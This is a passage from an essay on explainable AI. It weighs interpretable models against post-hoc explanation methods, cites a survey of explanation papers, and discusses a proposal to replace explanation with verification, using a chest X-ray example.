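Using an interpretable model is good advice where it predicts about as well as the alternatives, as it often does on tabular data, but the advice is harder to follow for images and language. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer interpretable models when feasible, but say that many modern models have no known interpretable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Their main complaint is that research produces methods without first defining what they are for.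 They used a language model to analyse 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% gave a formal definition of the goal and 11% included a user study.

Scientists can also draw wrong conclusions from an interpretable model. The formula $x_1 - x_2$ is easy to read, but a reader could still misinterpret the weight of a suppressor variable. ARGMINN avoids some difficulties of attribution for DNA, but its motifs need laboratory tests just as much.

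In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose replacing most post-hoc explanation with verification. Experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to know how the system works. The paper describes a paradox in explaining a black box with a simpler model. If the simpler model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box. Otherwise, the explanation is either wrong somewhere or of unknown accuracy.

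The argument works against a simple model meant to stand in for the whole network, but not against a narrower answer. For example, when the auditor replaces a neighbouring field and the decision changes, the result is exact for that image and that replacement, although it leaves most of the network unexplained. Afroogh and colleagues criticize only explanations meant to build users' trust and accept that the same tools can help with debugging.

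For a doctor deciding whether to trust one flag on a chest X-ray, verification seems more useful than a heat map, since tested confidence scores identified false flags better than heat maps did. But experts can verify predictions only on the cases they have, so a network that relies on patients' posture could pass at every available hospital, whereas a heat map might at least lead experts to suspect the problem.
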